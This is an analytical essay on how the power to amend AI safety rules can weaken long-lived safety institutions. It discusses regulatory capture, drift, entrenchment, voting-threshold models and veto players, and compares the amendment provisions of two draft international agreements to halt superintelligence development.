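# Who can change AI safety rules: amendment power as a weakness in long-lived safety institutions

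## How safety rules get changed, and why that is a weak point

An AI safety regime is a set of rules that limit how developers build and release AI systems, together with the bodies that apply those rules. The rules may be in a statute, an agency's regulations, a treaty, or a frontier safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. In nearly every case, somebody has amendment power, the legal or practical ability to change the regime's rules, including the rules for changing them. This power matters most in a regime that has to last, because many different people will hold it over the decades.

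Any procedure that lets people correct a safety rule also lets those bound by the rule weaken or remove it. Suppose a country limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model, and a commission of five can change the limit by majority vote. After three years, researchers find that the limit is too low because it blocks a class of medical models that pose no particular danger, so the commission raises it. Two years later, the largest developers want it raised again so that they can train a system whose dangers nobody has measured. The procedure is the same, so they need to persuade three commissioners. The legislature could have denied the commission the power to change the limit, but then the medical models would have stayed blocked too.

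Drafters of constitutions have faced the same problem for much longer. *Constitutional Amendment Procedures* (Böckenförde, 2017), a primer for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, explains that a constitution that is too hard to amend blocks necessary reforms and eventually loses its usefulness and legitimacy. If amendment is too easy, the government of the day can erode rights and institutions.

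### Ordinary rules and the amendment rule

The training limit in the example is an ordinary rule. The provision for five members and a majority vote is the amendment rule, the procedure a change must pass. It sets out who proposes a change, who votes, what majority they need and what happens if they disagree. If three of the five commissioners can rewrite the amendment rule, a clause requiring four votes for an increase won't stop them from raising the limit, because they can delete the clause first. The constitutional lawyer Dieter Grimm, whom Böckenförde quotes, argues more generally that a constitution loses its function once politicians can change the framework in the same way that they make decisions within it. Grimm wants the two kinds of decision to differ in who makes them as well as in the size of the majority.

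The right to propose changes can carry more power than it appears to. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) analyses a mathematical model in which one person, the agenda setter, puts a series of proposals to the vote and can adapt each one to the policy left in place by the previous vote. The voters look ahead, and the setter cannot make binding promises about later proposals. Even so, the setter gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium (every pattern of play in which nobody would gain by acting differently), whatever the policy was at the start. The result depends on the setter's freedom to keep proposing, and on a condition about preferences that holds where policies can vary in many ways. Nobody on a commission would have that much power if any member could propose changes, but a chair with the sole right to propose would come closer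 to it, particularly if the chair could bundle the training limit with fees, deadlines and exemptions.

The voters may be commissioners, legislators, member states or the public. A wider electorate does not always make change harder. In Botswana in 2001, several constitutional amendments passed on a turnout of less than 5 per cent. The required majority can be a share of the votes cast or of the whole membership. Böckenförde gives the example of a body of 100 members in which 60 vote for a change, 20 vote against and 20 abstain. The change has more than two thirds of the votes cast, but falls short of the 67 votes needed for two thirds of the membership. This difference could matter a good deal on a safety commission. If members with ties to industry have to sit out a vote, every absence lowers the number of votes needed to loosen a rule when only votes cast are counted. Very high majorities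 let a small group block everything, and the trade-off between passing bad changes and blocking good ones is partly a matter of arithmetic. Some constitutions also require a delay. The Dutch parliament has to approve an amendment twice, with a general election in between, and the second approval takes two thirds of both houses.

If nobody agrees, the result is what Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, call the fall-back position. They note that the law generally fixes it, so the proposer can't change it. In local spending, which they study, it might be last year's budget or zero, and voters who face zero will accept a proposal they would otherwise turn down. For a safety rule, the fall-back is normally the existing rule, so if the commission deadlocks, the limit stays. But a sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless somebody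 renews it, so a deadlock over renewal ends the rule.

Drafters can also adopt a one-way change rule, which makes limits easier to tighten than to loosen. For example, the commission might need three votes to lower the limit and all five to raise it. An agreement can also contain a relaxation condition, which the parties must meet before they loosen its limits, such as having a reliable test for a particular danger. Somebody then has to decide whether the test is reliable, and the developers will care who makes that decision.

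### How a rule can end

A safety rule can lose its force in at least nine ways:

- Formal amendment: the holders of the amendment power change the text, for instance by doubling the training limit.
- Repeal: they delete the rule.
- Postponement: the rule stays on the books while its starting date moves back, perhaps more than once.
- New exceptions: the limit stands, but models for research or defence no longer fall under it.
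- Reinterpretation: officials or judges read the old words in a new way, deciding, say, that "training" does not include later refinement of a finished model.
- Non-enforcement: the regulator learns of violations and does nothing.
- Loss of budget: the legislature cuts the money for inspectors, or holds it level while their work grows.
- Override by a higher law: a national statute displaces a state's, or a court finds that the rule conflicts with the constitution.
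- Exit by a party: a state leaves the treaty, or a company leaves a voluntary pact.

Only amendment and repeal always require the formal amendment power. A legislature must amend its own statute to postpone it, but a regulator can often grant a delay or an exemption under powers it already holds, and the remaining routes don't change the text. A very strict amendment rule therefore gives less protection than it seems to.

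Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, use political scientists' terms for two of the quieter ways to change a policy. "Conversion" means adapting a policy to new purposes, often by reinterpreting its rules, and "layering" means placing a new policy on top of an old one so that the old one works differently. Adding a fast-track licence for favoured developers while leaving the training limit formally unchanged would be layering. Galvin and Hacker also explain that opponents of a popular rule may prefer to block updates to it rather than attack it, because in American politics blocking is generally much easier than updating, and the public finds it harder to see and to trace to anyone in particular.

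### Capture, erosion, drift and frozen error

Capture means steering a rule or its revision away from the public purpose and towards the interest of the regulated party. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the norm, and that industries acquire regulation and run it mainly for their own benefit. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that observers diagnose capture far too readily. Their definition covers regulation "in law or application", so a habit of not enforcing can count, but it also requires intent and action by the industry. A rule can therefore benefit firms without capture, as it did when the imaginary commission unblocked the medical models. To establish capture by their standard, one has to define the public interest in terms that others can dispute, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry pushed for the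 move effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

Evidence that an industry has captured its regulator can easily fall short, as one much-quoted letter shows. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the older the commission under that act became, the more it would incline to "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have repeatedly cited the letter as proof that even the earliest American regulators belonged to the industry, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it is a prediction by one man who may have had an interest in the matter. They also distinguish weak capture, in which the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, from strong capture, in which it would be better off with no regulation or a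 wholly new scheme. Evidence that developers bent one revision of a safety rule would therefore not by itself be a reason to scrap the regime.

Erosion is the gradual weakening of a regime through changes, delays or exceptions that each look small. If a commission raises the training limit by a fifth every year, no single increase is dramatic, but after ten years the limit is about six times as high. Erosion can result from capture, but it can also result from ordinary accommodation that nobody planned.

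A rule drifts when its text stays the same but the world changes, so that it loses its effect without anyone deciding to change it. *Litigating Policy Drift* (2023) separates two causes, frozen numbers and frozen categories. In 1934 Congress put a $200 tax on machine guns and some other firearms. The tax was worth more than $4,000 in 2023 dollars, enough to deter most buyers. It was still $200 in 2023, when that sum had lost about 95 per cent of its value. Inflation can also make a rule stricter. The limit on individual campaign contributions stayed at $1,000 per candidate from 1976 to 2002, while the purchasing power of that sum fell by more than two thirds. Staffing can drift too. At the time of writing, the agency that enforces the main US wage and hours law had as many investigators as in 1948 and six times the caseload.

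A limit on training computation can become outdated in two ways. The number stays fixed while methods improve, so the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year. The type of computation it covers can also become outdated. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes reasoning models that gain new abilities from extra computation when they are used. A rule that counts only training computation would not cover that extra computation.

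A frozen error is a mistake in the original rules that stays in force because the amendment rule is too demanding. A drifting rule, by contrast, may once have been right. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, considers frozen errors nearly inevitable when legislators write special rules for a new technology. Scientists still dispute the health effects of moderate drinking after centuries of experience with it, and lawmakers know far less about generative AI. Once they enact their guesses, Dickinson writes, "Error becomes law." Dickinson would rely mostly on general law on fraud, contract and injury, which judges adapt case by case. That approach is reasonable for harms that a court can compensate afterwards, but poorly suited to a catastrophe.

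### Entrenchment and lock-in

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules. The obvious method is legal, such as requiring a larger majority. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, call this formal entrenchment and argue that politicians get the same result by functional means, without changing any procedure. They imagine a coalition that has passed climate rules and expects to lose power. It could try for a constitutional amendment or a statute that declares itself unrepealable. It could also set up a market in emission permits, which would create businesses with a stake in keeping the rules, or give broad authority to a sympathetic agency. Their real example is Social Security, the American public pension. Congress could repeal it by an ordinary vote, but it has resisted cuts for generations because so many people defend it. A safety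 regime might gain similar defenders, such as companies paid to audit AI developers.

Lock-in means that nobody can realistically change an institution or a set of values any longer. Entrenchment comes in degrees and can be reversible, but it might end in lock-in, whether or not anyone intended that. Lock-in has a moral downside as well as a practical one, because it uses up moral option value, the value of keeping the ability to act on better moral views that people may reach later. On the practical side, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) conclude in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that a good single world body for AI could be very useful, but that locking in an inadequate one might be worse than having no central body.

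### Why AI sharpens the dilemma

The case for making rules easy to revise is unusually strong in AI because the technology changes within months. The computation used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold each year between 2010 and 2024, according to figures that Kolt and colleagues cite. At that rate, a limit set at ten times the computation used for the largest existing model would begin to restrict new models in less than two years. Drafters cannot rely on forecasts either. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics questions, to remain difficult for AI for at least several years. OpenAI's o3 model then solved over 25 per cent of them, compared with 2 per cent for earlier models, and later models have solved far more.

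Kolt and colleagues conclude that the rules must be able to adapt quickly, and that regulators may have to act on incomplete evidence because the harm may spread too far while they wait for more. This mainly supports tightening rules quickly and gives much less support to loosening them quickly, although many amendment rules treat the two alike. The prominent AI frameworks they examined provide for revision but do not specify what information would justify it.

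Every revision, though, also gives firms a chance to shape the rules in their favor. Dickinson writes that regulators struggle to hire people who understand current systems, and that even those people lack inside knowledge of how firms tune and deploy them. So officials ask the companies, which have a strong incentive to recommend standards that match what they already do. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that regulatory capture does not require corruption. A large developer may also gain a lot of money from one altered clause, while each voter loses very little. In 2018, California legislators rushed to pass a consumer privacy law to head off a ballot initiative. They relied partly on wording from lobbyists and industry insiders, which softened the law.

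Changing the number of regulators does not obviously help. Cihon and colleagues note that a central institution gives lobbyists a single place to go, but a patchwork of institutions favours whoever can afford to send people to all of them. A central institution also "might break before it bends", because the features that keep it stable can stop it from adapting.

### The positions and the facts they depend on

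People who accept all this still disagree about what to do. Some would entrench the core safety rules so that no developer or passing government could loosen them. Others would keep the rules easy to correct, since early rules are likely to be wrong. Mixed designs fix the aims, leave the details adjustable and put expiry dates on some provisions. People also disagree about whether the power to revise the rules should belong to expert bodies or to elected bodies and the public. The most radical proposal is to have AI systems enforce rules that no human can change.

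This disagreement is partly about values, including how much weight moral option value deserves, but a large part is about facts. One factual question is which legal forms last, since perfecting an instrument's amendment rule achieves little if the next government can cancel the instrument. Another is whether revision in practice usually favours the regulated industry, which would strengthen the case for entrenchment. That case also depends on whether hard-to-change rules endure, because a limit that nobody can amend is of little use if the parties respond by ignoring it or withdrawing.

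## The trade-off between admitting bad changes and blocking good ones, in numbers

An amendment rule can fail by letting a harmful change through or by blocking a needed one. A small voting model illustrates the size of the trade-off between these failures. In the model, nine council members control a safety rule and vote once a year. Each member independently backs a needed correction with probability 0.8 and a harmful loosening with probability 0.4. These probabilities are illustrative assumptions, not estimates for any real council.

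Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analysed committees of this type, whose members share an aim but make mistakes. If each member backs a proposal with probability p, the chance that it gets at least k of the nine votes is

Σ C(9, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)⁹⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to 9,

where C(9, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of nine. Take a threshold of seven. A needed correction gets exactly seven votes with probability 36 × 0.8⁷ × 0.2² = 0.302, exactly eight with probability 0.302 and all nine with probability 0.134, which makes 0.738 in total. For a harmful loosening the same three terms are 0.0212, 0.0035 and 0.0003, or 0.025 in total.

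| Threshold | Needed correction passes in a given year | Harmful loosening passes in a given year | At least one harmful loosening passes in 30 years | Average wait for a needed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 98% | 27% | nearly 100% | 1.0 years |
| 7 of 9 | 74% | 2.5% | 53% | 1.4 years |
| 9 of 9 | 13% | 0.03% | 0.8% | 7.5 years |

The 30-year figures are based on one harmful attempt a year. With a seven-of-nine threshold, the chance that all 30 attempts fail is 0.975³⁰, or about 47 per cent. A harmful change is therefore more likely than not to pass within 30 years, even though the risk in any single year is only 2.5 per cent. Requiring unanimity nearly removes that risk, but a correction then takes more than seven years on average.

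Even the weakest of these rules is better than leaving the decision to one member, who would pass 80 per cent of needed corrections and 40 per cent of harmful loosenings. The French mathematician Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, if voters judge independently and each is more often right than wrong.

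The number of voters also affects how hard a given fraction is to reach. Dixon and Holden (2011), in *Constitutional Amendment Rules*, imagine a two-thirds rule under which each voter decides by tossing a coin. A change passes 50 per cent of the time with three voters, 19 per cent with twelve, and less than 1 per cent with a hundred. A legislature that enlarges its safety council but keeps the same fraction may therefore unintentionally make the rules harder to amend.

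### When members change their minds together

The model's weakest assumption is that voters err independently. Secret ballots do not guarantee this, because voters who never speak to one another may still have read the same misleading report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes and notes that they usually make voters more likely to err together.

Votes on the US Supreme Court, which also has nine members, are far from independent. The court decided 42 per cent of its opinions unanimously in the 2024-25 term, according to Truscott and Feldman in *Download the SCOTUSblog Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term*. Independent justices would be unanimous that often if each joined the winning side with a probability of about 0.91. But they would then split with the six Republican appointees on one side and the other three justices on the other in fewer than one case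 in 2,000, whereas the actual court split that way in about 9 per cent of cases.

Suppose each year has a one-in-ten chance of a lobbying campaign that raises every member's probability of voting for the harmful loosening from 0.4 to 0.8. With a seven-of-nine threshold, the yearly chance that the loosening passes becomes 0.9 × 0.025 + 0.1 × 0.738, or 9.6 per cent, and the 30-year risk rises from 53 to 95 per cent. The 30-year risk under a unanimity rule rises from 0.8 to 34 per cent.

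Nearly all of the increase under unanimity comes from members all being persuaded in the same year. Their average support for the loosening rises only from 0.40 to 0.44, and if they still voted independently at 0.44, the 30-year risk would be 1.8 per cent. Adding members would not help much. A very large council with a threshold between 40 and 80 per cent would reject nearly every harmful proposal in an ordinary year but pass nearly every one in a lobbied year, and the chance of at least one lobbied year in 30 is 96 per cent.

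### Making loosening harder than tightening

A one-way change rule might require five votes to tighten and eight to loosen. With independent members, the 30-year risk of a harmful loosening is then about 11 per cent. A needed tightening passes almost at once, but undoing a rule that is too strict takes 2.3 years on average. This trade-off looks good only when members are independent. With the lobbying included, the risk rises to 76 per cent, more than twice the figure for unanimity.

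That comparison is unfair to the one-way rule, though, because it treats a harmful loosening as permanent. Suppose instead that after each one somebody proposes restoring the old limit every year, and that members back the restoration with probability 0.8. If a is the yearly chance of a harmful loosening and b the yearly chance of a restoration, the council spends a share a/(a + b) of its years under the loosened rule in the long run. With the lobbying included, the shares are:

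| Rule | Share of years under a harmfully loosened rule |
|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 26% |
| 7 of 9 | 12% |
| 9 of 9 | 9% |
| 5 to tighten, 8 to loosen | 5% |

The one-way rule now does best, because unanimity makes mistakes rarer but also harder to reverse. The share of years is the better measure if a loosened limit does damage only while it is in force. The 30-year risk matters more if a single bad year could bring a catastrophe, or let a developer release a dangerous model that others copy, since restoring the limit afterwards wouldn't undo the damage.

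### How strict the threshold should be

Sah and Stiglitz derive the best threshold from the members' abilities and a ratio they call β, the expected loss from bad proposals divided by the expected gain from good ones. If good and bad proposals are equally common, β is the damage from one harmful loosening divided by the benefit of one needed correction.

A needed correction gets exactly eight of nine votes with probability 0.302, and a harmful loosening does so with probability 0.0035, so that tally is about 85 times as likely for the correction. The council should therefore require unanimity only if a harmful loosening does at least 85 times as much damage as a correction does good (β ≥ 85). This cutoff falls by a factor of six for each vote fewer in the tally. Seven of nine is the best threshold when β is between roughly 2.4 and 14, and a bare majority is best only when β is below 0.4.

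Lobbying also makes a high tally much weaker evidence, because in a lobbied year a harmful proposal gets the same support as a good one. Even a unanimous vote is then only about ten times as likely for a needed correction as for a harmful loosening. If the harm is more than ten times the benefit, the council would do better to reject everything than to use any threshold. Sah and Stiglitz set aside cases where rejecting everything is best, but such ratios are easy to imagine for rules against catastrophe, and they are where a ban on amendment looks most attractive. β would be far lower for the blocked medical models in the earlier example. However, the calculation treats each proposal as a single decision, so it leaves out the effects of a correction staying blocked for decades.

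The best-known general account of the trade-off is Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). It distinguishes external costs, which other people's actions impose on a person, from decision-making costs, which she bears by taking part in an organised activity. One chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, plots both against the number of people who must agree. External costs fall as that number rises and reach zero at unanimity, since nobody will knowingly consent to her own loss. Decision-making costs rise, slowly at first and then steeply. A rational person choosing a voting rule picks the number that minimises their sum. Nothing in this reasoning favours a simple majority, and she will want something close to unanimity for decisions that could do her severe damage. Another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, notes that dictatorship would be the most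 efficient rule if only decision-making costs mattered.

The steep rise near unanimity comes from bargaining, which the voting model omits. When any five of nine votes are enough, the others can replace a member who demands too much for her vote. Under unanimity they need every vote, so each member can gain by holding out. The 7.5-year estimate of the wait is therefore probably too low. If hold-outs reduce the probability that each member supports a needed correction from 0.8 to 0.7, the wait under unanimity rises to 25 years, and at 0.6 it rises to 99.

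Two of Buchanan and Tullock's conditions fit AI safety badly. A unanimity rule eliminates external costs only if everyone affected has a vote, but most of the people an unsafe model might harm would have no seat on the council. Buchanan and Tullock also assume that people choose the voting rule without knowing which side of later disputes they will be on, which gives them a reason to pick a rule that works well for everyone. A large AI developer can predict that it will often want limits loosened, so it has a reason to press for an easy loosening procedure from the start.

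### Veto players

The model is based on how many votes a change needs, but who holds a veto can matter as much. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy. If the council requires unanimity, every member is a veto player. If it requires seven of nine votes, no single member is a veto player, but any three can block a change together. Tsebelis shows that adding a veto player never makes change easier, and that two veto players leave less room for change the further apart their preferences are.

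This suggests protecting a rule by adding a second body rather than raising the threshold in the first. Suppose two separate councils must both approve a change, each by seven votes of nine. If all 18 members judge independently, the 30-year risk of a harmful loosening is 1.9 per cent and the average wait for a correction is 1.8 years. Requiring unanimity in a single council lowers the risk to 0.8 per cent but makes the wait four times as long. The benefit of a second council depends on the two being open to different influences. The risk is 7 per cent if the lobbying reaches only one of them, but 82 per cent if the same campaign wins over both, which is not much better than with one council.

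Tsebelis later applied the idea to constitutions in *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* (2025), with an example that shows another weakness of the averages above. Seven legislators hold positions on a line from left to right, and five of them move to the right, some of them far. If a change needs five votes, only a slight shift is possible, because the third legislator from the left must agree to it and has barely moved. If it needs six, nothing can change, because the second legislator has not moved at all. In the voting model, every member forms a new opinion each year, so a correction always passes eventually. Real members keep their views, so under unanimity one firm opponent can block a correction for as long as she stays on the council.

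According to the same work, adding an alternative route to an amendment rule can make more of the rules changeable, but adding a further requirement never can. For example, requiring eight of nine votes to raise a safety limit gives little protection if a minister can also raise it alone.

### Control of the agenda, and drift

The calculations so far assume that the council faces one harmful proposal a year and that nobody chooses its wording or timing. If there are four attempts a year under a seven-of-nine threshold, and members judge each one afresh, the 30-year risk rises from 53 to 95 per cent, even without lobbying. A chair who controls the agenda can also wait for a year when sceptical members are absent. Limiting how often the council may reconsider a rejected proposal to loosen the rules would reduce the number of attempts, but it would also delay a proposal that the council had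 rejected by mistake.

The model also assumes that nothing changes in a year when no proposal passes. This is unrealistic for AI rules, because a fixed limit on training computation allows more capable systems as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given level of capability halves each year, developers will need less than a hundredth of the original amount after the 7.5 years that a correction takes under unanimity, even if every harmful proposal fails. Tsebelis declines to say whether political systems should generally change policy quickly or slowly, since that depends on whether the existing policy is good. But he thinks they must be able to act when doing nothing would leave people with something worse than the policy they started with. A strict threshold therefore protects a computation limit best if the limit adjusts to better methods without a vote.

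## The case for making the core rules very hard to change

Advocates of entrenchment usually want it for only a few rules. They accept that officials will have to revise test procedures and reporting deadlines, but they want the central prohibitions, such as a ban on training systems that could cause a catastrophe, to survive recessions, lobbying campaigns and changes of government. The people who write such a prohibition can predict that others will later want to loosen it for bad reasons, and entrenchment lets them make that harder in advance.

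### Self-binding and its limits

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to pull the ropes tighter if he begs to be released. He knows he will change his mind and decides beforehand that the later wish should not count. The philosopher Jon Elster built a theory of self-binding around the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). His *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) recounts how many writers have understood constitutions in the same way, as a people's attempt to foresee its own unwise decisions and put some of them out of reach. Spinoza gave the example of the Persian kings, who could not repeal an established law even though their subjects worshipped them as gods.

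The biblical story that Spinoza cites does little to recommend entrenchment. Jealous officials persuade King Darius to sign a decree designed to trap Daniel, and the king then cannot repeal it to save Daniel from the lions. Entrenchment protects everything in a rule when it becomes permanent, including anything the wrong people put there.

Elster also came to doubt that constitution-makers mainly bind themselves. The historian Jens Arup Seip had objected that in politics people only try to bind others. Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his own earlier view. He points out that Ulysses constrained his rowers too, by putting wax in their ears.

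A statute that limits what developers may train binds others from the start, and entrenching it also binds later governments, which may be led by another party and never agreed to it. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how to reconcile the consent of the governed with a founding convention that pre-empts their later consent. Part of his answer, drawing on Madison's reply to Jefferson, is that settled rules help later generations govern themselves, because they do not have to rebuild their institutions before they can decide anything. This argument is stronger for rules about elections than for a limit on training computation, so the case for entrenching the limit has to rest on what would probably happen if it were easy to change.

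### Policies that are best only in advance

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives a reason to bind governments with rules even when nobody is weak or corrupt. Suppose a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain. If people build there anyway, its best option is to build dams and levees. People know this, so they build houses there, and the government pays for the dams. Each decision is the best one available at the time, but everyone would have been better off under a law against building there.

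The same thing could happen with a training limit. A developer might consider building a $10 billion data centre that is useful only for training above the limit. If the government later raises the limit, the developer makes a $3 billion profit and the public bears a risk worth $7 billion, for a net loss of $4 billion. If the limit stays, the $10 billion is wasted. A government that can revise the limit will raise it once the data centre exists, because losing $4 billion is better than losing $10 billion. The developer foresees this and builds. If the government could not raise the limit, the developer would not build, and nobody would lose anything.

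In the two-period version of Kydland and Prescott's model, society wants to maximise S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂), where π is the policy in each period and x is what private people do. Their early behaviour, x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂), depends partly on the later policy they expect. Their later behaviour is x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). Officials who choose π₂ when the second period arrives take x₁ as given, so they set

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0.

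Somebody choosing the whole plan in advance would add a further term to the left-hand side:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) · [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

This term measures how the expected later policy changes early behaviour, and how much society gains or loses as a result. It is zero if developers ignore future policy when they invest, and it may be large if they spend billions in the hope of a later exemption. Officials cannot solve the problem by being more far-sighted, because they already consider every future effect of their decision, and the early behaviour is in the past by the time they decide.

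The committee that awarded the two economists the Nobel Prize (2004) called this time consistency problem the paper's key insight. The economist David Henderson suggests that one can see the US Constitution, enforced by independent courts, as a way of handling the problem. The argument supports committing to a rule, but the rule need not contain a fixed number. Kydland and Prescott allow a policy to depend on later observations, so a plan could state in advance how a training limit will change as methods improve. Their argument is less useful for discoveries that nobody planned for, because the model leaves out the advantage of a government that is free to respond to them.

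### Who gains from loosening, and what it can undo

Suppose a looser limit is worth $2 billion to one developer and imposes an expected cost of $10 on each of 300 million people. The expected costs total $3 billion, so the change does more harm than good. The developer would still find it worthwhile to spend hundreds of millions on lobbying, while no individual has a reason to spend more than $10 opposing it. A strict amendment rule doesn't remove this imbalance, but it requires the developer to persuade more people, which makes lobbying more expensive and gives opponents more opportunities to stop the change.

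Advocates of entrenchment put even more weight on irreversibility. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, want governments to halt the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that the halt needs to come before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control that system's use as well as the training of others like it.

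Their own draft agreement shows how hard it is to withdraw a model after its release. It would ban training above a limit that 50 to 100 models had already exceeded by mid-2025. Because developers have openly released many of those models, the drafters think it infeasible to stop people using them, so they propose banning only large amounts of further training.

Delay can also do permanent harm, since people may die while a strict rule holds up a useful medical model. Entrenchment is easiest to defend where the possible harm from loosening the rule is so much larger than the benefit that almost no majority vote would be strong enough evidence for doing it, as in the earlier voting calculations.

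### The legal devices

Drafters can make a rule hard to change in several ways, which guard against different dangers. A supermajority requirement stops a narrow coalition from changing the rule on its own. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers for any amendment. Early international organisations went further and required unanimity, because states believed that decisions imposed against their will would violate their sovereignty, according to *Lit review of some international organisations*. Unanimity was meant to protect governments, and any protection for the rules was a by-product.

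Requiring a second vote after a waiting period guards against temporary pressure. Italy's parliament must approve a constitutional amendment twice, at least three months apart. In the nine-member voting model with occasional lobbying, a harmful loosening has a 9.6 per cent chance of getting seven votes in a given year. If it had to pass in two consecutive years, and lobbying in one year did not make lobbying in the next more likely, the chance would be 0.9 per cent. A needed correction would pass both votes 54 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for a single vote. That tradeoff is worthwhile against temporary campaigns, but a developer with a permanent lobbying office can keep up the pressure until the second vote.

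An unamendable clause protects certain rules that no majority can change. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the principle that the states take part in legislation, or the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. Germans had already seen a two-thirds requirement fail to protect a constitution. In March 1933 the Reichstag voted by that majority to let Hitler's government make laws that departed from the constitution, after the authorities had arrested or driven out the Communist deputies.

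Even the German clause may not be absolute. Under Article 146, the Basic Law would lapse if the German people freely adopted a new constitution, and the protected principles could arguably lapse with it. An AI safety regime could use a similar clause to protect an aim, such as preventing anyone from building a system able to destroy humanity, without making any particular number permanent.

### Repealing the protective clause first

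Legislators can delete an unamendable clause and then change what it protected, unless the clause also protects itself. The commissioners in the earlier example could do the same with the four-vote requirement. Portugal's 1976 constitution listed principles that amendments had to respect, including collective ownership of the main means of production. In 1989 the Portuguese parliament amended the list itself and opened the way to large-scale privatisation in the same revision. Germany's Article 79(3) does not mention itself either, though most German constitutional lawyers hold that it is unamendable by implication.

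The usual remedy is to entrench the protective clause as well. In 1929 the parliament of New South Wales required a referendum to abolish its upper house, and also to repeal that requirement. After a change of government, both houses passed bills in 1930 to do both without a referendum. The courts blocked them, and in 1932 the Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal, agreed. The clause held because a higher law, a British statute of 1865, required colonial legislatures to follow whatever "manner and form" existing law prescribed when changing their own constitutions.

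Legal philosophers have disagreed about whether an amendment rule can apply to itself. The Danish jurist Alf Ross argued that it cannot. Suppose a constitution says that only a referendum can change it, and a referendum then transfers that power to parliament. The new rule gets its validity from the old one but contradicts it, and no valid argument has a conclusion that contradicts one of its premises. Ross concluded that such changes depend on an unwritten higher rule that requires people to obey the authority named in the amendment clause until that authority names a successor.

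The English philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that the contradiction disappears once each rule is given dates, because the old rule applies until the referendum and the new one applies afterwards. He also distinguished two kinds of all-powerful legislature. If a parliament's power is "continuing", it cannot bind later parliaments, because each of them has full power too. A parliament with "self-embracing" power can use it once to limit itself and its successors permanently. Both are logically possible, and the practice of courts and officials determines which kind a country has. Peter Suber, an American philosopher, thought the paradox more serious than Hart did. In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990) he argued that legal systems function despite it, because an amendment is valid if the people and officials concerned accept it.

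On Hart's or Suber's view, careful wording is not enough to protect an entrenched AI rule. Somebody with real authority also has to refuse to recognise an improper repeal. Courts in New South Wales did this, but there is no comparable court above two great powers that agree to ignore a treaty between them.

### The draft superintelligence agreement

The MIRI researchers' proposal exists in two versions with very different amendment rules. One is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the other is the agreement in the November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues. Both prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computation, and require oversight of runs above 10²². Both also require owners to keep any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (which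 together cost about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored facility.

| | Book-site treaty | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Executive council | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | Initially the United States and China |
| Amending an article | Acceptance by all parties | Consensus of the council |
| Changing a training limit | Technical body proposes, majority of council members voting approves | Technical body proposes, either council member can veto |
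| Exempting an activity from the limit | Two thirds of the council | Technical body decides, either council member can veto |
| Emergency change by the technical body's head | Lasts 30 days, then needs a majority | Lasts 30 days, then needs consensus |

The book-site treaty protects its articles far more strongly than the November agreement does. One third of the parties must support an amendment before anyone formally considers it, and a single refusal then defeats it. *Article XIV* makes amendment slightly easier if the council recommends the change, because silence for 90 days then counts as consent. Under the November agreement, the US and Chinese governments can together rewrite any article. Other parties can recommend amendments, which the council can ignore. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the council may "perhaps ultimately" still consist of only those two countries. Scher and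 colleagues defend the small council, arguing that no agreement is viable without both powers and that fewer parties can respond faster.

Both drafts address the repeal-first loophole. The book-site treaty requires an amendment to change voting procedures, and the November agreement requires an amendment to change the governance structure. The November requirement adds little protection, because the two governments that can amend the articles can also amend the amendment rule.

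The training limits are much less secure than the articles. The book-site council can meet with ten of its fifteen members, so six votes may be enough to raise the limit for everyone. Exempting a single activity, such as medical technology, takes two thirds of the council, so states that fail to win an exemption could try to raise the general limit instead. Under the November agreement, the technical body can authorise exemptions above the limit, and these stand unless the United States or China objects.

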